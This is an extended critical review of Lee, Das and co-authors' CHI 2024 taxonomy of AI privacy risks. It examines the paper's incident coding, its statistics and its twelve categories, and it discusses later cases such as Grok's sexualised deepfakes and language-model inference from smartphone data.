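# The Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks by Hao-Ping Lee, Sauvik Das and Co-authors (CHI 2024)

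## The question, Solove's categories and the 321 incidents

*Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* is a 2024 research paper about how artificial intelligence (AI) changes the risks to personal privacy. Hao-Ping Lee, Yu-Ju Yang, Thomas Serban von Davier, Jodi Forlizzi and Sauvik Das wrote it. Von Davier was at the University of Oxford and the other four were at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where Lee was Das's doctoral student. The paper appeared in the proceedings of CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, which met in Honolulu that May. Das's site, *Human-Centered Security, Privacy & AI*, lists it as a best paper. Rigby's *CyLab Researchers Develop a Taxonomy for AI Privacy Risks* summarises a Carnegie Mellon news item that credited the work to researchers at CyLab, the university's security and privacy institute.

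The taxonomy lists twelve kinds of privacy risk. For each kind, the authors used 321 reported incidents to judge whether AI had created the risk, made it worse or left it unchanged.

That question is narrower than whether AI threatens privacy, because it means separating what AI adds from what would have happened anyway. Lee and colleagues open with three cases. Clearview AI, an American company, trained a face recognition model on photographs scraped from the web, and police departments reportedly used it to identify people, including Black Lives Matter protesters. A Californian artist found photographs that she believed came from her private medical record in LAION, a dataset behind several image generators. In January 2023 the streamer QTCinderella pleaded with her followers to stop sharing links to a site with AI-generated pornography of her. Medical photographs leaked long before anyone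 trained a model on them, but it is harder to find a precedent for a realistic pornographic video that nobody filmed.

Lee, Das and their co-authors used only reported incidents because talk about AI mixes real abilities with imagined ones. Earlier lists of AI privacy risks, they point out, were based largely on risks that researchers had imagined or survey respondents feared. They also had in mind the people who build AI products. Lee had earlier interviewed 35 of them and found little awareness of the privacy risks specific to AI, and little incentive or support for dealing with them.

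### From sixteen problems to twelve

To say what AI changes, one needs a picture of privacy from before. The authors took theirs from Daniel Solove, an American legal scholar, who in 2006 sorted the privacy problems found in law into sixteen types and four groups:

- **Collection:** surveillance and interrogation.
- **Processing:** aggregation, identification, insecurity, secondary use and exclusion.
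- **Dissemination:** breach of confidentiality, disclosure, exposure, increased accessibility, blackmail, appropriation and distortion.
- **Invasion:** intrusion and decisional interference.

Solove's taxonomy suited the purpose because it predates modern AI and is not tied to any technology. Scholars have never agreed on what privacy is, and using the taxonomy let Lee, Das and their co-authors avoid that argument.

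Lee et al. dropped four of Solove's sixteen categories because no incident matched them: interrogation, blackmail, breach of confidentiality and decisional interference. They also merged appropriation, the use of someone's identity to serve another's ends, into distortion, the spreading of false or misleading information about a person, because appropriation always occurred with distortion in the incidents. They acknowledge that the two can in principle occur separately. An advertiser who clones a singer's voice without permission but openly labels the clip as synthetic has appropriated the singer's identity without misleading anyone, and the merged category does not clearly cover that case.

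Eleven of Solove's categories remained, and Lee, Das and their co-authors added one of their own, phrenology/physiognomy. It covers the use of AI to infer personality, social or emotional attributes from a person's body, such as sexual orientation from a photograph. The name comes from two discredited practices, reading character from the skull and from the face.

Some categories kept Solove's name but changed in scope. In his taxonomy, increased accessibility covers anything that makes information easier for more people to reach. In the incidents, it typically meant the release of a dataset for building AI models, so Lee et al. narrowed their working definition to match. A category narrowed this way will show an effect of AI in nearly every case it contains, because cases without one no longer fit it well.

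### Created, exacerbated, unchanged

The three verdicts depend on an AI system's *capabilities* and *requirements*. Its capabilities are what it can do, such as identify, infer or generate. Its requirements are the data, sensors and computing infrastructure it needs to do these things.

Lee and colleagues say that AI **creates** a risk when its capabilities or requirements are "fundamental enablers" of that risk, as with deepfake pornography. AI **exacerbates** a risk when it is not the root cause but increases the risk's scale, scope, frequency or intensity. Governments could photograph travellers before face recognition existed, but a system that needs millions of faces gives them a reason to do it at every airport. In all other cases, AI has **not meaningfully changed** the risk. When attackers stole the user database of ProctorU, an exam-monitoring company whose product included AI, they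 exploited a weakness that any online business might have had.

The definitions rest on a counterfactual test of what harm would remain without the AI. The test works well at the extremes but is less clear in the middle, because a task that a clerk could do once, but that no number of clerks could do a billion times, fits both of the first two definitions. The Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks places identification under both.

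"Created" also means less than it may suggest, since every created risk except phrenology/physiognomy is a new form of something already on Solove's list.

### Choosing the incidents

The incidents came from the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open, public-interest resource. Members of the public can submit cases, and people with a background in journalism curate them. Lee and co-authors took a snapshot on August 16, 2023, when the repository held 1,049 entries. It had grown by September 2024, when it held 1,009 incidents and 411 "issues", according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

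Of the 1,049 entries, 364 were tagged for privacy issues. Two coders read the linked material for each and discussed whether it met three criteria. The product had to claim to use AI, machine learning or some other "algorithmic" approach; it had to have reached real users; and the case had to involve a risk to those users' privacy or an actual breach of it. The coders kept 310 entries. They dropped 21 that had nothing to do with AI, such as virtual-reality apps and unrelated data leaks, and 33 that raised no privacy risk, mostly complaints about bias, inaccuracy or copyright.

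To check for privacy risks the tag might have missed, they reviewed a random tenth of the 685 untagged entries, 69 in all, in the same way. Eleven involved privacy risks, which brought the total to 321. From here on, *incident* means one of these 321 entries.

The tests are somewhat looser than they sound. The first depends on what a company claims, so ordinary software sold as AI can get through. Some of the paper's own examples don't clearly meet the second, deployment. One is a face recognition system for football stadiums that the Italian government was only "on the verge of implementing" in 2019, and another is an academic model that guesses sexual orientation from photographs. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the incidents "fact-checked" in *Shaping the future*, but the paper describes coders reading the linked sources to decide whether a case was relevant, which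 is different from verifying the reporting.

### Labelling them

Each incident received one or more *risk labels*, which are categories from the list of twelve. Lee worked out the definitions on a first batch of 132 incidents, in discussion with the other four authors. A second author learned the scheme, coded the same 132 independently, and resolved every disagreement with Lee through discussion. To test reliability, both then coded 65 new incidents independently. One coder labelled the remaining 124 alone.

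On the batch of 65 the authors report a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.94. Kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses the label. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The correction matters most for rare labels. If two people each attached a label to a random 5% of cases, they would still agree on about 90% of cases, nearly always because neither applied the label, but their kappa would be around zero.

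A score of 0.94 is very high by the usual standards. The lowest score is 0.84, for secondary use, and five categories score 1. Some of those perfect scores must be based on very few cases. Exposure applies to 17 of the 321 incidents, so a batch of 65 would contain three or four examples if they were evenly spread. Still, there is no sign in these figures that the coders struggled to tell the categories apart.

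The figures cover only the categories. The two coders went through all 321 incidents together and decided by discussion whether AI had created the privacy risk, exacerbated it or left it unchanged. Because they did not first judge separately, there is no kappa for these verdicts, which answer the paper's question. The verdicts need a reliability test more than the categories do, because two readers can fairly easily agree on whether someone is under surveillance, but to decide whether AI was the "root cause" they must judge what would have happened without it.

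### The counts

The table gives the number of incidents under each label and the verdicts, where the paper states them or its subtotals add up to the whole category. For three categories, the paper describes AI's effect in general terms without dividing the cases, so the table marks them "no count".

| Category | What it covers | Incidents | Created | Exacerbated | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
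| Surveillance | Watching, listening to or recording a person | 150 | 0 | 134 | 16 |
| Identification | Linking data to a person's identity | 124 | 124 | 0 | 0 |
| Aggregation | Combining data to infer more than each piece reveals | 49 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Phrenology/physiognomy | Inferring character or feelings from the body | 27 | no count | – | – |
| Secondary use | Using data for a new purpose without consent | 39 | 0 | 33 | 6 |
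| Exclusion | Giving people no notice of, or control over, the use of their data | 149 | 0 | 73 | 76 |
| Insecurity | Protecting stored data carelessly | 17 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Exposure | Revealing what people are brought up to conceal | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Distortion | Spreading false or misleading information about a person | 20 | no count | – | – |
| Disclosure | Improperly sharing a person's data | 45 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
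| Increased accessibility | Making sensitive data easier for many to reach | 23 | – | no count | – |
| Intrusion | Disturbing a person's solitude in physical space | 160 | 0 | 154 | 6 |

AI created or exacerbated the privacy risk in 298 of the 321 incidents (92.8%). Lee and colleagues conclude that AI meaningfully changes privacy risks and that people who build AI products may need privacy guidance specific to AI.

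An incident counts towards the 298 if AI made a difference to at least one of its labels, and most incidents carry more than one. The twelve counts in the table add up to 820 labels, about two and a half per incident. At least 133 of these (16%) are marked as unchanged, and the 70 labels in the three categories with no stated split could include a few more. Lee and colleagues give neither total. Their bar chart shows the three verdicts for each category, but the bars carry no figures and the scale runs to 160, so the missing splits cannot be read from it exactly.

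So AI had an effect on at most 84% of labels, compared with 93% of incidents. The labels it didn't affect are unevenly spread across categories. In exclusion, the third most common category, AI made no difference in 76 of 149 cases. Only 23 incidents were untouched by AI, so at least 53 of those 76 cases must belong to incidents that count toward the 93% because of another label. For example, when a company secretly feeds customers' photographs to a face recognition system, the face recognition depends on AI, but companies could hide how they used customers' data without it.

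The selection of incidents also raises the 92.8%. The coders removed 21 entries at the start, including data leaks unrelated to AI, but they kept the ProctorU breach, which looks much the same, and counted it as unchanged. Putting all 21 back as unchanged cases would only lower the figure to 87%. The choice of database has a larger effect, because AIAAIC collects controversies about AI and an event is more likely to be included if AI seems to have played a part in it. The 92.8% therefore describes AI products that caused privacy controversies. It is not the chance that adding AI to a product will change its privacy risks, because products that never caused a controversy are not counted.

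### How far the sample reaches

The counts are a poor guide to how common each kind of harm is, first because the dataset probably misses many privacy incidents. The paper's own check of 69 untagged entries found 11, or 16%. At that rate, the 685 untagged entries would contain about 109 privacy incidents, roughly 100 of which nobody examined. The estimate is rough because the sample is small (the 95% interval is about 60 to 180), but even the low end is sizeable next to a dataset of 321. The missed incidents may also have a different mix of labels from the tagged ones, because entries probably go untagged when privacy was not the main complaint.

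The repository itself records only some of the incidents that occur. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents combines how readily people notice and report a harm, how widely the system is used, and how often it does harm each time someone is exposed to it. A shop camera that recognises faces is visible and makes a good news story, while a model that infers a pregnancy from shopping data may never be noticed. The gap between the 124 identification incidents and the 49 aggregation incidents could reflect a difference in visibility as easily as a difference in the harm done.

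Mengesha and colleagues worked with other databases, but the same problem affects AIAAIC. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of harms to children that drew partly on AIAAIC, lists a heavy reliance on English-language sources and a bias towards acute, legally visible events. It adds that one product can generate many entries, so a count of incidents is not a count of separate failures. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says of the AI Incident Database, a rival collection, that such data typically reflect "reporting behaviour more than occurrence".

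AIAAIC also has a slant. In its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, it particularly invites cases of demonstrable harm and cases where a lack of transparency contributed to a controversy. Exclusion, the failure to tell people what happens to their data, is nearly the same as a lack of transparency, so some of the 149 exclusion incidents may be included because the curators were looking for such cases.

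Lee and colleagues defend the dataset's coverage of *kinds* of risk. They do not claim to measure prevalence, and they warn against reading the dataset as representative of every possible privacy risk. All the risks in the 11 extra incidents already appeared among the tagged ones, which they took as a sign that more cases would not yield more categories. This is weak evidence, because a category as rare as exposure, at about 5% of incidents, would be absent from a random 11 more than half the time.

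Their second check is better. They gathered 15 AI privacy incidents independently, from social media posts, academic literature and elsewhere, and looked for them in both databases. AIAAIC contained 13 and the AI Incident Database only 5. AIAAIC also had close equivalents of the two it lacked, involving the same technology in a different product.

A third check, reported in a footnote, found lower coverage. Lee et al. sampled 50 of the 151 entries in the AI Incident Database that contained the word "privacy". Twenty were not about AI products or not really about privacy. AIAAIC had 17 of the other 30, a coverage of 57%, well below the 87% for the 15 hand-picked incidents. But the 13 missing cases (surveillance, data breaches, deepfakes, physical intrusion) all resembled incidents that the taxonomy already covered. AIAAIC seems to miss many events but, as far as anyone has checked, few types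 of event. All three checks looked for gaps only among harms that somebody had noticed and written about, so they could not have found a kind of privacy harm that its victims never discover.

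## Privacy risks the paper says AI creates

Lee and colleagues judged that AI had created a new risk, rather than worsened an existing one, in cases from six of the twelve categories: identification, aggregation, phrenology/physiognomy, exposure, distortion and disclosure. They attribute the new risks mainly to what AI can do, and the worsened risks mainly to the data it needs.

### Identification and aggregation

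**Identification** links data to a particular person. Surveillance, the most similar risk, doesn't require knowing who the person is. A camera over a stadium gate watches everyone who walks through, but it identifies them only when software matches their faces to a list. AI creates this risk by automatically matching faces, voices and other biometric data. Facebook's Tag Suggestions, since withdrawn, found people in photographs that others had uploaded and could notify them even if nobody had tagged them. Facebook had 1.4 billion daily users at the time, and the feature could identify people faster than users could by tagging their friends by hand.

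**Aggregation** combines pieces of data about a person to infer something that no single piece shows. It differs from identification, which establishes who someone is. AI adds the ability to find patterns and make forecasts. In 2018, Argentina's government used a model to predict teenage pregnancy in low-income areas from the names and addresses of girls whose identities officials already knew.

### Created, or only made worse?

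The authors do not always keep created risks separate from exacerbated ones. In their method section, they give "robust identification even with low-quality images" as an example of exacerbation, but in their results they count seven incidents of that kind as created, including models trained to recognise people in masks. They repeat the inconsistency elsewhere, describing identification from poor data as an exacerbated risk at the start of the results and as a created one in the discussion.

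Scale is a more doubtful reason to call a risk created, because the paper's definition of exacerbation includes it. Lee et al. count 20 identification incidents and 23 aggregation incidents as created because AI did the job "at scale". They count another 73 identification incidents and 5 aggregation incidents as created because of "ubiquity", meaning that cameras and sensors carry the risk into shops, classrooms and homes. This seems close to the greater "scope" in the same definition. They sort the surveillance and intrusion cases that AI affected under the same two headings, but call all 288 labels exacerbated.

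The paper's discussion hints that AI's capabilities create risks while its data requirements exacerbate them, a rule that might save the distinction between created and exacerbated risks. But the paper's definitions allow either cause to create or exacerbate a risk, and it attributes many of the intrusion cases it calls exacerbated to AI's capabilities. A better defence is that AI may fairly count as creating a risk when it enables a task that no number of people could do by hand, but that reasoning would also make much of surveillance a created risk. Solove had already described aggregation in 2006 as a problem that was growing as computers improved, which sounds more like exacerbation.

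If the scale, ubiquity and low-quality cases were all reclassified as exacerbated, the number of created labels would fall from at most 251 to 123. If the 35 cases that depend on speed were reclassified too, it would fall to 88, and identification, by far the largest created category, would be empty. The 92.8% would not change, because it counts both created and exacerbated risks. The argument for AI-specific guidance would also still hold, since developers need to know about risks that AI makes much worse. But the narrower claim that AI creates new *types* of risk would be weaker. It would rest on forecasting, deepfakes, reading character from the body and some disclosures, some of which have other problems.

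### Inference since 2023

The paper covers incidents only up to August 2023, and inference from personal data has since become much easier. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), Radway, Robert and colleagues built an app called PRIVA-SEE to test what language models could infer from the data on a phone. The 465 participants, all US adults, installed it on their own phones. It uploaded ten photographs, the current location, and up to 5,000 contacts and 5,000 calendar entries. Two open-weight Llama models, both from 2024 and well behind today's best, drafted inferences, and a further step picked the five that were most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate.

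Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate and another 16.7% somewhat accurate. About one in twelve concerned a medical condition. One participant confirmed a history of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and a current prescription for Concerta.

Radway and colleagues compare their result with an earlier finding that large data brokers were right only 24.4% of the time about people's age bracket and gender. The comparison favors PRIVA-SEE because the brokers had to answer a fixed question, whereas the models could choose what to guess and could be vague, as in one inference about a suburban homeowner with a "moderate to high" income. But a company with more data, newer models and no three-minute limit would probably do better than a university prototype.

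This may not be a new risk. One model flagged a possible pregnancy because a calendar entry contained the word "ultrasound", and a flatmate who read the calendar could have done the same. AI makes it easy to do this to every user of an app, so it again seems to exacerbate an existing risk.

A case in Solove (2026), *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, is more plausibly new. The American retailer Target predicted which customers were pregnant from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins, a connection few cashiers would have made. Solove accepts that people can make many inferences crudely without AI, but he thinks AI's distinctive power is to find patterns they don't see. The taxonomy's aggregation cases include both kinds of inference.

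Solove's main concern is that inference weakens privacy law. Most privacy laws require a company to tell people what data it collects, and then rely on their consent or their failure to opt out. Target's customers knew they were disclosing a lotion purchase but not a pregnancy, so their consent did not cover the pregnancy. Many laws also give extra protection to *sensitive data*, such as health or religion. If purchases can reveal someone's health, they are arguably sensitive too, and by the same reasoning so is nearly all data. Solove concludes that the line between sensitive and other data has become almost impossible to draw. Solow-Niederman (2022), in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, had similarly argued that individuals cannot anticipate which harmless-looking data they ought to protect.

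Radway and colleagues' results give the point about consent some support. After seeing the inferences, participants were less comfortable with granting apps access to all four kinds of data, and 52% said they would change how they handled permissions. Evidently the usual pop-up had not told them what they were giving away. (They may also have said what they thought privacy researchers wanted to hear, as the authors acknowledge.)

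The point about sensitive data seems a little too pessimistic. Colorado's privacy rules, which IAPP's *Privacy by proxy* describes, have a category of "sensitive data inferences", such as deducing someone's religion from a visit to a mosque. Companies must delete these within hours, with some exceptions. Because the rule applies to the inference, nobody has to decide whether location data is sensitive in general. The rule helps less when the inference is about someone who never dealt with the company. Nearly a quarter of PRIVA-SEE's inferences were about "the user or someone close to them", and the people in a contact list had not consented to anything.

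### Reading character from the body

**Phrenology/physiognomy**, the category the authors added to Solove's list, depends on AI's ability to learn a correlation between almost any input and any output. For example, DeepScore analysed people's voices to predict how deceptive they were, and insurers and lenders used it to pick low-risk customers.

Lee and colleagues separate physiognomy from aggregation because physiognomic inferences are unfounded and because people can't control the shape of their face. Aggregation mostly uses factual records, such as purchases, that people know about and can partly control. They also fear that institutions will take up discredited ideas again because a computer now produces the results, which would harm society at large.

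Neither ground clearly separates the categories. The Argentine model used names and addresses, which teenagers don't choose either, and DeepScore used speech, which people can partly control. Aggregation can also produce equally baseless inferences. Without analysing anyone's face, one of Radway and colleagues' models generated a guess about a participant's involvement in the LGBTQ+ community based on the neighbourhood's reputation for diversity.

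The sexual-orientation classifier nicknamed "Gaydar" shows that AI can harm people even when its inferences are correct. Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who published it in 2018, reported that it inferred sexual orientation from photographs more accurately than humans did. Suppose a similar classifier is right about 80% of gay people and 80% of straight people, and someone runs it on 1,000 people, 50 of whom are gay. It will label 230 people gay, 40 correctly and 190 wrongly. In a country that punishes homosexuality, all 230 would be in danger, and the 40 would also have had a secret revealed. A more accurate classifier would mislabel fewer straight people but expose more gay people.

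People do seem to mind false inferences. In Radway and colleagues' study, participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Accuracy and comfort were only weakly correlated overall (0.263). When an accurate inference made someone uncomfortable, the most common explanation was that the subject was sensitive or private. Both error and exposure bother people, so a category defined only by error would be incomplete.

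The paper's examples are not limited to erroneous predictions. Lee et al. include systems that predict a person's age, ethnicity and even name from their face. Age is not one of the personality, social or emotional attributes in the paper's definition, and estimating it from a photograph is not pseudoscientific. A correctly predicted name belongs under identification. Ethnicity might count as a social attribute, and the method section uses a looser definition, "sensitive personal attributes", that mentions it. But the cited ethnicity research targeted Uyghurs, a minority in China, and a system that picks out Uyghurs correctly is hardly less dangerous than one that makes mistakes.

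A better reason to keep the category is that these inferences need only a single photograph or recording, while aggregation by definition needs several pieces of data, and people can't avoid showing their faces in public. This reason applies whether the inference is right or wrong, and the category would then include inferences about ethnicity and age. Its name would have to change, since "phrenology" implies that the predictions don't work.

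"Created" is also a slightly odd label here, because people were judging character from faces centuries before computers existed, and the paper itself describes a revival.

### The fake nude: exposure or distortion?

**Exposure** means revealing intimate things that people have learned to conceal, typically about the body. **Distortion** means spreading false or misleading information about someone. All the distortion cases and ten of the 17 exposure cases involved generative AI, while the other seven exposure cases involved attributes that AI inferred. In one exposure case, people used TecoGAN, a tool for sharpening video, to fill in genitals that censors had blurred. In one distortion case, people used Prime Voice AI, a voice generator, to clone celebrities' voices and make the clones utter racist remarks about the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

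Lee and colleagues classify a fabricated nude as exposure rather than distortion. The obvious way to separate the two categories would be to limit exposure to true information. A fabricated nude would then be distortion, because the model invented the body and the picture reveals nothing about the real one.

The largest recent case suggests they had a point. In late December 2025 the social network X added a button for editing other people's images with Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. Users began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, often in public threads where anyone could see the results. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that it made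 about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the nonprofit extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images to the 4.6 million that Grok had made. The figure for children must rest on about 100 images in the sample. The totals also include images that aren't fake nudes, because many users asked for bikinis. The numbers are still very large even with a generous allowance for error.

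The fullest official account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). X and xAI told the commissioner that users were primarily responsible for what they generated. He rejected this and found that the companies had broken Canadian privacy law, because they had no valid consent from the people depicted and a reasonable person would consider the practice inappropriate. xAI had assessed the privacy risks beforehand and rated occasional sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk. Both companies disputed the findings but agreed to outside audits.

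The commissioner held that a deepfake is personal information even when what it shows is inaccurate, because it appears to be about a particular person. He accepted that the characteristics shown may not belong to that person, yet he then described sexualised deepfakes as "disclosing" deeply personal characteristics. Lee and colleagues ran into the same difficulty.

If every cloned-voice clip carried a clear notice that it was fake, much of the damage to the speaker's reputation would go. On X, many of the requests to Grok were visible above the pictures, so few viewers can have thought the pictures genuine, yet the women were no less humiliated. That counts against calling the harm distortion, but exposure doesn't quite fit either, since nobody learned anything true. Solove's category of appropriation, which the paper folds into distortion, describes the wrong better. Without that category,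 it makes sense to label a fabricated nude as both distortion and exposure, which the taxonomy allows.

Fake nude video is fairly clearly a risk that AI creates. Still images are a less clear case, because a skilled retoucher could fake a nude photograph long before AI. AI has changed who can make one and who appears in it. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of 24,105 AI-made nude images and related items posted to the forum 4chan over 41 days, found that most targets were no longer celebrities. Posters asked for images, and 22.6% of the requests got a response. Ordinary people whom nobody would have paid a retoucher to humiliate are now at risk, but by the taxonomy's definitions that is an increase in the scope of an existing risk.

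Chan (2026) reported in *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images* that Ireland's regulator also treated Grok as a privacy matter and opened an inquiry under EU data protection law. The EU has since taken a more direct approach by banning AI nudification tools. The ban took effect in the first week of December 2026, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. With the tools banned, regulators don't have to decide what kind of information a fake nude contains.

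### Disclosure, created and exacerbated

**Disclosure** is the improper sharing of someone's data. It involves real information, unlike distortion, and the information needn't be intimate, unlike exposure. The paper's cases don't always keep disclosure and exposure distinct. The Chinese city of Shenzhen put jaywalkers' names and photographs on roadside screens, and Lee and colleagues count this as exposure, although people aren't brought up to hide crossing a road.

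Disclosure is the only category in which Lee, Das and their co-authors find that AI creates some risks, exacerbates others and leaves others unchanged. They argue that AI creates a risk when it infers facts that the raw data did not contain and someone passes them on. It exacerbates the risk when an organisation hands over records to train a model. It makes no difference in other cases, such as ordinary sharing with the police.

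The main example of AI exacerbating disclosure comes from Britain's National Health Service, which shared 1.6 million patients' records, including HIV diagnoses and mental health histories, with Google to develop a model for detecting acute kidney injury. Hospitals passed records to outside researchers long before AI, but a developer who wants to train a model has a reason to ask for far more records.

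The cases in which the paper says AI creates a risk are harder to accept. Its example is a "Safe City" system in Myanmar, whose cameras recognised faces and number plates and alerted the authorities to people with criminal histories. The system identified people by matching a face or plate to an existing record, and did not infer their criminal histories.

Even when AI infers something new, such as a pregnancy from a shopping basket, only the inference is new, and the taxonomy already covers that under aggregation. Sending the result to an advertiser is the same act as sending any other customer record. It still makes sense to label the disclosure separately, because a company can infer a pregnancy without sharing it, and sharing it leaves the customer worse off.

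## Privacy risks the paper says AI worsens, and four it did not find

Lee and colleagues found no case in which AI had created a new risk in the other six categories, which are surveillance, intrusion, exclusion, secondary use, insecurity and increased accessibility. AI can worsen these existing problems, usually because someone wants data to train a model or sensors to supply its input. These six categories account for 538 of the 820 labels, or about two thirds.

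### Surveillance and intrusion

**Surveillance** means watching, listening to or recording what a person does. AI made it worse in 134 of the 150 cases. In 32 of them it increased the amount of data collected, and in the other 102 it spread cameras, microphones and other sensors into more places. For example, South Korea's Ministry of Justice tried to build a system for screening travellers from photographs of over 100 million foreign nationals who had entered through the country's airports. The authors argue that there would be little incentive to collect so many photographs without software to sift them.

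In the remaining 16 cases AI made no difference, because people supplied their own data to use the product. For example, someone might upload a video to have software track their body movements. The paper's other example, estimating a car's speed from a video, is odd because the driver may be someone other than the uploader.

**Intrusion** means disturbing a person's solitude in physical space. The authors attribute 113 of the 160 cases to large centralised systems, such as the one a pharmaceutical university in Nanjing installed to monitor students' attendance and learning behaviour. Another 41 involve everyday products such as Ring, a smart doorbell that can record the neighbours. AI did not change the risk in the remaining six. In one of these, shops showed customers personalised advertisements on digital screens, which would have been just as intrusive without AI.

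Surveillance records what people do, while intrusion disturbs their solitude. Enterprivacy Consulting Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, a one-page guide to Solove's categories, gives an example of each. A website that tracks a visitor's cursor carries out surveillance without entering anyone's physical space. An augmented reality game that sends players onto private residential land intrudes on the residents, even if it records nothing about them.

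The incidents of surveillance and intrusion are much harder to separate. AI worsened 154 cases of intrusion, and Lee et al. trace all of them to some form of "surveillance infrastructure". They use smart doorbells to illustrate both categories. They place an employer who tracks staff through their phones' location under surveillance, but one who uses smartwatches and webcams under intrusion. IAPP's summary of the taxonomy says that AI invades people's solitude "often through surveillance measures".

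The paper doesn't report how often the surveillance and intrusion labels apply to the same incident. Of the 321 incidents, 150 have the surveillance label and 160 have the intrusion label, so the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 150 incidents. At least ten intrusion incidents must therefore lack the surveillance label. The authors also merged categories that always occurred together, so surveillance and intrusion presumably sometimes occurred apart. The kappa scores, 0.88 for surveillance and 0.94 for intrusion, don't show the overlap because they measure how consistently the coders applied each label.

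Overlap between risks fits Solove's own view of privacy. In a reply to two critics in the *North Carolina Law Review*, Solove (2026) describes privacy as a plurality of similar yet different things that share family resemblances. Overlap is more of a problem for a paper that counts cases, because one camera can count towards two risks. The effect is limited, though, since dropping every intrusion label would lower the share of labels that AI affected from at most 84% to at most 81%.

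A stricter rule would count something as an intrusion only if people would object to it even if it recorded nothing. Under that rule, the shop screens would be intrusions, but most doorbells would count only as surveillance.

### Exclusion and secondary use

**Exclusion** is the failure to tell people how their data is being used and to give them control over it. **Secondary use** means taking data collected for one purpose and using it for another without consent. They often occur together, but either can occur alone. A shop that secretly films customers to count them, and uses the film for nothing else, commits only exclusion. If a dating site emails its members to say that it will train a face recogniser on their photographs unless they object, it gives them notice and some control. But members who don't object haven't necessarily consented, so using their photographs this way is secondary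 use.

Of the large categories, exclusion best shows the limits of AI's effect. Lee and colleagues judge that AI worsened it in 73 of 149 cases, in which developers had a reason to gather personal data without asking because they wanted large training sets. LAION-5B, the dataset in which the Californian artist found her medical photographs, was the largest open collection of captioned images when it came out in 2022, and it is hardly feasible to ask everyone pictured in a collection that large for permission.

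In the other 76 cases, the only wrong was the secrecy. For example, a short-term rental company scored would-be guests' trustworthiness from their public social media posts without telling them. The guests would have been just as uninformed if an employee had read the same posts without telling them.

That verdict is a little stricter than the paper's treatment of aggregation. The paper describes a start-up that scanned thousands of social media posts to assess babysitters, and classifies the risk as created by AI because no human could do this at scale. The rental company's algorithm presumably had the same advantage. For exclusion, AI seems to count only when it is the reason for collecting data, not when it is just the means of using it. This is defensible, because the remedy in the 76 cases is to tell people how their data is being used, and a company can do that whatever software it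 runs. Those cases call for ordinary privacy rules and give little support to the argument for AI-specific guidance.

Efforts to make AI fairer can also add to exclusion. A face recognition system that works badly on some groups needs more images of their faces, and Lee, Das and their co-authors warn that developers may collect these without adequate consent. In 2019, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of annotations on a million facial images, to support research on accuracy across genders and skin colours. Its terms prohibited commercial use, but Amazon and Microsoft were later accused of using it to improve their own face recognition software.

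AI worsened secondary use, the use of personal data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, in 33 of the paper's 39 cases. In 11 of these, developers reused a public dataset for something other than its original purpose. In the other 22, a company built new capabilities from personal data it already held. AI made no difference in the remaining six cases. In one of them, German police looked for witnesses using location data from Luca, a COVID-19 contact-tracing app. Governments have put personal data to far worse uses without AI. In the Enterprivacy guide's example, American officials used the census to find and intern people of Japanese descent during the Second World War.

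The paper's examples of secondary use include Clarifai, an AI company that had dealings with the dating site OkCupid and used its members' photographs to build a service for estimating a person's age, sex and race. In March 2026 the FTC, the American consumer protection regulator, alleged that OkCupid had broken its privacy promises by giving an unauthorised third party access to the data of millions of users. OkCupid agreed to a settlement that bars it from misrepresenting its privacy policies.

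The settlement carried no financial penalty, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), and nobody accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. In April Clarifai certified that it had deleted about three million photographs, and it told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. Deleting only the photographs would have left what the models learned from them intact. The deletions came about twelve years after the data changed hands in 2014.

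### Insecurity and increased accessibility

**Insecurity** is carelessness in protecting stored data from leaks and improper access. Lee and colleagues found 12 cases in which AI did not change this risk and five in which AI made it worse.

Verkada, a start-up selling internet-connected security cameras with face recognition, is one of the cases classed as unchanged by AI. Hackers gained access to its cameras at Tesla, in jails and in hospitals. The authors reason that any company can make this kind of security mistake. They also concede that the cameras' AI gave the intruders added capabilities, since it could track a particular face over time and filter people by gender or the colour of their clothes.

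That concession is hard to reconcile with the verdict, because a risk that AI intensifies should count as exacerbated. A thief who can search stolen footage for one person can do more harm than one who must watch all of it. The verdict holds only if the label covers the carelessness and not its consequences, and a company deciding how well to protect its cameras should consider them.

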